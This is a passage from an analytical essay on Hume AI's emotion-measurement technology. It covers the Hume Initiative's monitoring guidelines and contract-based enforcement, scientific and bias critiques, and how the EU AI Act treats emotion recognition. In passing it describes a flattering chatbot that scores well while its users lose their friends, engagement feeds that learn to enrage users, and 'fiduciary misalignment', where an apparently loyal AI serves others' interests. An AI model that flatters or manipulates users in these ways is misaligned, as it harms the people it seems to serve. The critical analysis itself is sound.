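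After release, the recommended monitoring depends on the number of daily users and the level of risk. An app is high risk if it operates in a high-risk area or if people use it for more than an hour a day on average. Between 30 minutes and an hour makes it at least medium risk. To count as low risk, it needs both a low-risk area and average use below 30 minutes. The minimums for an app with 10,000 to 100,000 daily users are:

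| Risk | Measures | Random sample | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2, including one from Tier 1 | 200 users a week | Not required |
| Medium | 3, including one from Tier 1 | 300 users a day | Not required |
| High | 4, including two from Tier 1 | 1,000 users a day | Required, anonymized |

A companion app with 50,000 daily users who spend an average of 70 minutes a day on it would be high risk because of the time alone. Its developer should sample 1,000 users a day, or 2% of them, and publish the results. A low-risk app of the same size, used for ten minutes a day, needs a sample of only 200 users a week, one thirty-fifth as many.

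The difference affects how quickly a developer can detect a change in well-being. With the figures used earlier, a developer needs about 6,300 people on each version to detect an improvement of 0.1 points. If each version had 50,000 daily users and the developer sampled different people each time, the high-risk app would reach that number in a week and the low-risk app in about 32 weeks. The scheme also gives companies a reason not to make their products too absorbing, because longer use brings closer monitoring and, for an app of this size, publication.

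The choice of measures is a weaker part of the scheme. The companion app's developer could pick four measures, two of them from Tier 1: users' laughter and other expressions, their present emotions, their satisfaction with the app and their repeated consent. A flattering chatbot could do well on all four while its users lost their friends. The Initiative recommends measuring emotions in the days or weeks after use, but only "if possible", and its table never requires a Tier 2 measure, however large the app. The samples also come from current users, so they exclude anyone the app has already driven away.

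Hume AI sold the measurement of expression, which the guidelines place in the top tier. The Initiative justifies this ranking on the grounds that software can record expressions often and without interrupting anyone, and that people are less likely to adjust them to make a good impression. It also tells developers to combine these measurements with self-reports. Even so, a committee without Cowen might have insisted on a slower measure as well.

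### Enforcement by contract

In 2022 Cowen said that Hume AI's terms of use required every customer to follow the guidelines, and that anyone pursuing an unsupported use could not use the platform. The company's developer documentation had the same requirement, which Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* applies to all commercial applications that incorporate the company's APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses its models. Cowen still described the terms of use as the means of enforcement in his October 2025 interview, according to the summary in TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*.

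A year before the guidelines appeared, committee member Desmond Ong pointed out that ethical guidelines by themselves carry no "hard" power. A contract between Hume AI and an app's developer adds some, because Hume AI could cut off a developer who broke the rules. But only Hume AI could decide to do so, and the people whose emotions the app reads are not parties to the contract.

There is little public evidence of how the company used this power. In *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* (2024), a software developer reports an email in which a Hume AI product manager said the company vetted all applications for compliance. The developer wanted to know how, and doubted that a company under pressure from investors could keep checking every customer as it grew. Neither Hume AI's published policies nor the Initiative's guidelines identify an outside auditor, a customer turned away or any monitoring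 results. Companies seldom announce which customers they refuse, so the vetting may have taken place. The lack of monitoring results is more significant, because the guidelines call for them to be published for any high-risk application with at least 10,000 daily users.

By late 2026 the contractual link to the guidelines had become hard to find. Hume AI's *Terms of Service*, updated on 5 October 2026, do not mention the Hume Initiative. They prohibit illegal use, harassment, fraud and interference with security. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 2025, bans impersonation without permission and the encouragement of self-harm, and requires customers to disclose when people are dealing with an AI agent. Neither document has a rule about optimizing for engagement or monitoring well-being.

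The guidelines may still apply indirectly. The terms incorporate any guidelines "applicable to the Service" that Hume AI posts on the service or links to from it. In June 2026 the index of the company's developer documentation, Hume AI's *Hume API*, still listed the page that makes the Initiative's guidelines compulsory. If that page is still in place and covers the product a customer is using, the guidelines are part of the contract. They therefore probably still bind some customers formally, though a customer could easily accept the terms without learning that the guidelines exist.

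Another clause forbids customers from publishing benchmarks or performance information about the service, which works against the principle of scientific legitimacy. A customer who found that Hume AI's software misread the voices of one ethnic group would break the terms by publishing the result.

Nothing in these documents extends the guidelines to Google, which licensed Hume AI's technology when it hired Cowen. A separately signed order overrides Hume AI's standard terms wherever the two conflict, so even a clear rule in those terms would not establish what Google agreed to. Cowen's move to Google doesn't make the guidelines apply there either, because they bind companies through contracts with Hume AI.

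### Who should write the rules

Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that the Initiative had "made some ethics documents" so that people wouldn't worry about what Hume AI was doing. He also thought the wording was too vague to restrain anyone, because developers who already opposed manipulation would agree not to manipulate and those who didn't care would find a way to justify it.

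Cook is right that terms such as "manipulation" are vague. Cowen distinguishes manipulation from personalization by its goal, and most developers think their goals are good. The monitoring table is much harder to dismiss as vague because it is clear what counts as sampling 1,000 users a day.

Cowen responds to the suspicion about motives by saying that ethical commitments are good for business. In 2022 he argued that a company with no plans to do anything unethical loses nothing by explaining what it won't do, and that customers will prefer a company that has made a public and perhaps legal commitment. He said the benefits had outweighed the costs so far.

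At that point Hume AI was a year old and had not yet launched its developer platform, so it had had few occasions to lose money by following its rules. Cowen's argument explains why a company would publish guidelines, but enforcing them is harder when a paying customer wants to do something they forbid. The company loses revenue if it refuses, and allowing the use costs it nothing unless someone finds out.

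The commercial incentive works only if outsiders can check whether a company follows its own rules. Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, proposed several methods for checking whether an emotion-reading system is scientifically valid, including review by an external board or auditor, accreditation and randomized trials. The same methods could show whether a company follows its own rules. Ong also divided responsibility between the developer, who must show that the system works and does no harm, and the operator, who must deploy it and handle the data responsibly. Under that division, Hume AI, as the developer, would have to provide this evidence itself rather than leave it to its customers.

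An engineering standard is an alternative to rules written within a company. In June 2024, IEEE published its *Standard for Ethical considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014-2024), written by a working group under Ben Bland, who had also sat on the Hume Initiative's committee. Its aims, to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation, are similar to the Initiative's, but its scope is wider because it covers systems that simulate emotions as well as those that detect them. A chatbot that acts affectionate without reading the user's feelings falls under the IEEE standard but arguably not under the Initiative's guidelines.

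In February 2026, IEEE approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, that covers AI companions and assistants. About 70 people worked on its 29 recommendations, according to the Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. The lab's Andrew McStay chaired the group. Under the recommendations, developers should avoid sycophancy and engagement tricks and design for well-being rather than time spent in an app, which is close to Cowen's position. However, companies can ignore a recommended practice, and IEEE has no service to withdraw from those that do. The Emotional AI Lab hopes that regulators and courts will cite the document as a benchmark for reasonable design.

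## Objections to emotion recognition, the law, and Cowen's replies

EU law goes further than any voluntary standard. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions from their faces or voices at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators worried about the power employers and schools hold over people, and they doubted the science behind the software. Cowen shares some of their doubts, and many of his replies to critics depend on distinguishing his own work from the technology they criticize.

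### Whether expressions reveal feelings

The best-known scientific objection comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors reviewed more than 1,000 papers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they examined the common belief that each of Ekman's six emotions has a facial expression that reliably indicates it.

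The evidence did not support the idea that facial movements reliably reveal emotions. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), a submission by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington, summarizes the findings. People do not reliably express an emotion with the same facial movements, so someone can be angry without scowling. No set of movements is specific to one emotion either, so someone who scowls may only be concentrating. Culture and context also change what a movement means. A later study of actors' faces by Barrett's group, described in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, also found that actors portrayed one emotion in many ways and that similar poses did not reliably go with one emotion.

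Cowen can accept most of this, since he also rejects the idea of six fixed expressions. He largely agrees with his critics about what the software can detect. Barrett and her co-authors wrote that software might detect facial movements but does not detect their psychological meaning, according to Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science*. Cowen wrote in 2022 that "emotion AI" is a misleading name because it suggests that AI can detect emotions, which seems "scary and impossible at the same time". He thinks the field measures expressive behaviour and physiological responses. Hume AI likewise told developers never to assume a one-to-one mapping between expression and experience, and not to treat its labels as direct inferences about how someone feels.

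Barrett objects that the raters in Cowen's Nature paper came from a single culture and picked from a list of emotion words, so the labels record only their interpretation of the expressions. If those raters label an expression "triumph" and it turns up at sporting events in Brazil and Japan, this shows that the expression occurs in similar contexts in both countries, but not that people there would call it triumph. The later experiment by Brooks and colleagues largely answers the point about culture because it collected ratings in six countries, but its participants still rated the faces on a list of terms supplied by the researchers.

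Cowen's distinction answers objections to the measurements better than objections to their uses. A voice assistant that responds sympathetically because a caller sounds sad is treating the caller as sad. His plan to use frustration as an error signal works only if people who sound frustrated usually are. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab made a similar point in a post on Hume AI's collaboration with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They credit Hume AI with more precision and credibility than older systems, but say it still relies on "reverse inference", working back from outward signals to inner states.

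Cowen replies that developers must test the link between expression and feeling in their own setting. That is the right test, but it leaves the hardest part of the science to his customers. Even if they confirm the link on average, it may not hold for a particular person. Barrett told the Guardian, in a 2024 feature that AOL republished, that a study can find an average that matches no individual in it.

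### A hostile "I love you"

The journalist who wrote that feature tested EVI by scowling at a laptop and saying "I love you" with as much bile as possible. EVI scored love at 1, the maximum, adoration at 0.642 and romance at 0.601, and replied that it appreciated the kind words. The public demo analyzed only the voice, so it could not detect the scowl.

Cowen offered two explanations. He said that Hume AI was trying only to understand people's overt expressions. He also said that the model understands tone of voice but had probably never heard anyone say "I love you" in that tone.

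The point about overt expressions does not work as a defence here, because a venomous tone is itself an overt expression and EVI was supposed to detect it. It would be a good defence if the journalist had hidden a feeling behind a pleasant voice. The gap in the training data is a more plausible explanation, but it implies that the scores depend on which words were paired with which tones in training, whereas a measure of tone alone would not need examples of those particular words.

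This was one sentence from one amateur actor, who admitted that bad acting might be to blame. A fair test would play the recording to other people, once as spoken and once with the words filtered out. If they heard contempt where EVI reported love, EVI would have failed at the task Cowen set for it, which is to predict what listeners hear. Hume AI's 2025 test of EVI 3 doesn't settle the matter, because its participants asked the same question in every emotion, so EVI 3 was never tested on affectionate words spoken in a hostile voice.

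Sarcasm creates that conflict. Matt Coler and his team at the University of Groningen trained a model on American sitcoms, including Friends, and it detected sarcasm 75% of the time. Software can therefore learn to detect some sarcasm, although sitcom actors probably signal it more clearly than a tired customer does.

### Bias, settings and percentages

Errors do more damage when they affect some groups more than others. EPIC cites studies by the researcher Lauren Rhue in which emotion-recognition systems often assigned more threatening emotions to Black faces than to white ones, regardless of expression. An employer who used such a system to screen applicants could reject someone because of this error.

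A system can also fail because it is used in a new setting. EPIC describes an "aggression detector" that a company sold to American schools after training it in a Dutch pub district. When ProPublica tested the detector in 2019, cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off.

Cowen agrees with much of this criticism. He wrote that early models relied mostly on posed pictures of white, able-bodied, young American undergraduates, and called the result "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out". His remedy is Hume AI's controlled data collection, which randomly assigns what people see or imitate. Hume AI also advised developers to fit its measurements to their setting, since anger sounds different on a football field than on a customer service call, and to test their product in every population that would use it.

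The advice would have helped with the aggression detector, and random assignment removes one important way bias gets into a model. But in 2023 Cowen told Brett that Hume AI's software measures expression "in a way that isn't biased by ethnicity". A careful design cannot establish that without a comparison of the finished system's errors across groups.

Suppose a call centre uses software to flag angry customers, and 50 of every 1,000 callers are angry. The software catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 calm callers, so about 30% of the flagged callers are angry. If it wrongly flags calm callers with a certain accent twice as often, then among 1,000 callers with that accent it flags 190 calm people along with 40 angry ones, and only about 17% of those flagged are angry. A manager who looked only at the share of angry callers detected, which is 80% in both groups, would miss this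 difference.

Edward Kang, who studies AI and sound at New York University, objects to the form of the results. He told the Guardian that an emotionally intelligent person doesn't usually claim to label everything people say and announce that someone is 80% angry, 18% fearful and 2% sad. Hume AI's scores aren't shares of a whole like these percentages, since the journalist's scores for love, adoration and romance add up to more than 2.

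Cowen also has good reason to report several scores rather than a single label, but Kang is right about the impression the numbers give. Someone who sees 0.642 beside "adoration" may well take it as a precise measure of what the speaker feels, and won't see a warning placed in the developer documentation.

### If the readings are accurate

Better accuracy would answer some of these complaints but worsen others. Randi Williams of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, told the Guardian that systems "tapping into the most human part of ourselves" create a high risk of manipulation for commercial or political gain.

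McStay and Bakir are more specific about how this could happen. They distinguish weak empathy, the ability to sense and respond to emotional states, from strong empathy, which includes sharing feelings and taking moral responsibility for another person. AI can have only the weak kind, but companies can use it to imitate the strong kind. People may then be deceived about what they are talking to, or come to depend on it. McStay and Bakir also warn of "fiduciary misalignment", in which an AI system that seems to be on the user's side serves someone else's interests.

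Cowen accepts the distinction. According to TWiT's summary of his October 2025 interview, he doesn't think AI should have human-like feelings, because simulated emotions could make it behave unpredictably or harmfully. He wants it to act as though the user's feelings matter. However, McStay and Bakir worry that users will respond to this behaviour as if someone cared about them, which becomes more likely as the imitation improves.

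Cowen's stronger reply is that refusing to measure emotion would not keep it out of AI. Cowen argues that neural networks with enough data already learn to recognize emotional behaviour, and that people have little insight into what the networks learn or control over how they respond. A feed trained only on clicks can still learn which posts enrage which users. If developers measured anger explicitly, they could at least see when the feed was provoking it and train the feed to stop.

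This is persuasive for a company that wants to stop. But selling the measurements also gives them to companies that could not have built such a system, and some of those will want to exploit what they learn. Inaccurate readings don't protect the public either. A company that judges an individual employee needs to be right about that employee, but an advertiser who targets a million people profits from a signal that is only slightly better than chance. It therefore matters whose interests the system serves, however accurate it is. Cowen addresses this with the Hume Initiative's rules, which bind only those who have agreed to them.

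### What the AI Act bans and regulates

The EU's rules apply to companies whether or not they have agreed to them. Applying the rules first requires knowing whether a product is an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret biometric data broadly to include faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, whether or not the data identify the person. Written text doesn't count, so software that detects anger only from the words of an email falls outside the definition. Software that detects only pain or fatigue also falls outside it, because these don't count as emotions.

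The Act also excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions", such as a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses them to identify or infer emotions. Software that reports that a newsreader is smiling counts as emotion recognition only if it also infers an emotion, such as happiness.

If a product does recognize emotions, Article 5(1)(f) bans its use in workplaces and educational institutions, including during recruitment and admissions, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. An employer may not use emotion recognition to detect burnout or monitor general well-being, and a school may not use it to assess how satisfied pupils are with their lessons.

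This affects the AI tutor Hume AI gave as an example in its documentation. If the tutor infers emotions from students' voices, a school cannot legally require students to use it, but a student can legally choose to use a similar language app at home.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Since 2 August 2026, organizations that use it have had to tell the people exposed to it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to do so. They don't have to say why they use it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. So someone could learn that a shop's voice assistant reads emotions, but not whether the shop uses it to calm customers or to sell them more.

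The Act also classifies these systems as high-risk, which brings requirements such as human oversight and monitoring after release. Those rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The amendment left the ban and the duty to inform people in place. Article 5 separately bans harmful manipulation and exploitation in any setting, so a company that read customers' emotions to exploit them could break the law even where emotion recognition is allowed.

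### A call centre under the Act

A call centre shows how much depends on whose emotions the software reads.

| Use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Detecting raised voices without inferring emotion | Not emotion recognition |
| Inferring a caller's mood only from a transcript | Not emotion recognition |
| Tracking employees' anger from their voices | Banned since February 2025 |
| Detecting customers' anger from their voices | Legal, with notice; high-risk rules from December 2027 |

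The European Commission adds that a call centre may use emotion recognition to train its staff, as long as the results don't reach human resources or affect anyone's job. The legal blog Technology’s Legal Edge points out that this exemption appears nowhere in the Act. It also suggests that a sales team may find the exemption hard to rely on, because a company that ranks its staff on a leaderboard and pays them by commission would struggle to prove that coaching based on their emotions had no influence on their pay or progress.

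The line between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion resembles Cowen's distinction. The 2024 Guardian feature suggested that a manager could arguably discipline an employee because software detected that she sounded grumpy, as long as it did not infer that she was grumpy. The Commission's guidelines have since made that argument much weaker. Under them, a company can't avoid the ban by referring to attitudes, and the ban covers a system that finds someone showing "an angry attitude".

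Hume AI's scores are a harder case, because they predict what observers would hear in a voice. EPIC had warned about a similar product from Retorio, which sells coaching software for customer service employees. Retorio said its AI only checked facial expressions, although it also told employees what emotions others might see in them. A call centre could describe Hume AI's scores the same way. But if a supervisor receives a score for anger and treats the employee as angry, that description is unlikely to help the call centre, because the Act covers expressions that someone uses to infer emotions.

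There is still some doubt about whether the system itself has to infer the emotion. Santalu, in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act?*, asks whether a system that only detects a smile becomes an emotion recognition system when a human concludes from the smile that the person is happy. The Commission's wording seems broad enough to include such a system, but only the courts can settle the question.

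The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) are similarly broad for systems outside workplaces and schools. Under the draft, software that infers callers' emotions is high-risk even if the call centre wants only statistics on customer satisfaction. So is a smart watch that tracks its owner's mood and shows the results to nobody else. AI companions that work from text are not high-risk on the ground of emotion recognition, but those that infer emotions from a user's voice may be.

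### Whether the ban is too broad or too narrow

In the October 2025 interview, Cowen argued that blanket bans might backfire by preventing researchers from finding out whether AI helps or harms its users. The EU's ban covers only workplaces and education, although TWiT's summary describes it as a general ban on attributing explicit emotion labels to faces and voices. A company may still measure how adults sound when they talk to a chatbot at home, as long as it informs them. Article 2(6) also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Cowen's objection would be strong against a general ban, but the EU's rules leave most of the research he wants legal.

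EPIC told the Dutch data protection authority that governments should prohibit emotion recognition in all contexts, and that the existing ban should have no exceptions, even for medicine and safety. EPIC argues that the systems don't work and that less intrusive methods are available. To prevent accidents by tired drivers, for example, a company can limit driving hours and use sensors that detect swerving.

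EPIC also has objections that better accuracy would not remove. Pupils and employees can rarely refuse monitoring, so their consent means little. People who know that software is assessing their faces may stop expressing themselves freely, and employees may have to act cheerful for the software on top of doing their jobs.

These arguments are strongest in the settings where the EU has acted. They are weaker for an adult who buys a watch to track her own moods and can take it off. EPIC also goes beyond its evidence when it says that emotion recognition will never be able to do what its makers claim. Barrett and her co-authors showed that facial movements alone are a poor guide to six emotions, but that does not rule out a useful signal from voice, words and context together.

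Cowen's objection does have force in schools. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two AI tutors frustrates pupils less, so it assigns pupils to them at random and uses software to compare how frustrated each group sounds. The software might misjudge many individual pupils, but if it made the same errors with both tutors, the comparison could still show which one was less frustrating. Unless the project qualified as pure research, it would probably be illegal, because the software would infer each pupil's emotions before anyone calculated the averages. The developer could still ask the pupils how they felt and look at their test results, which would provide fewer measurements but would not require recording children's voices.
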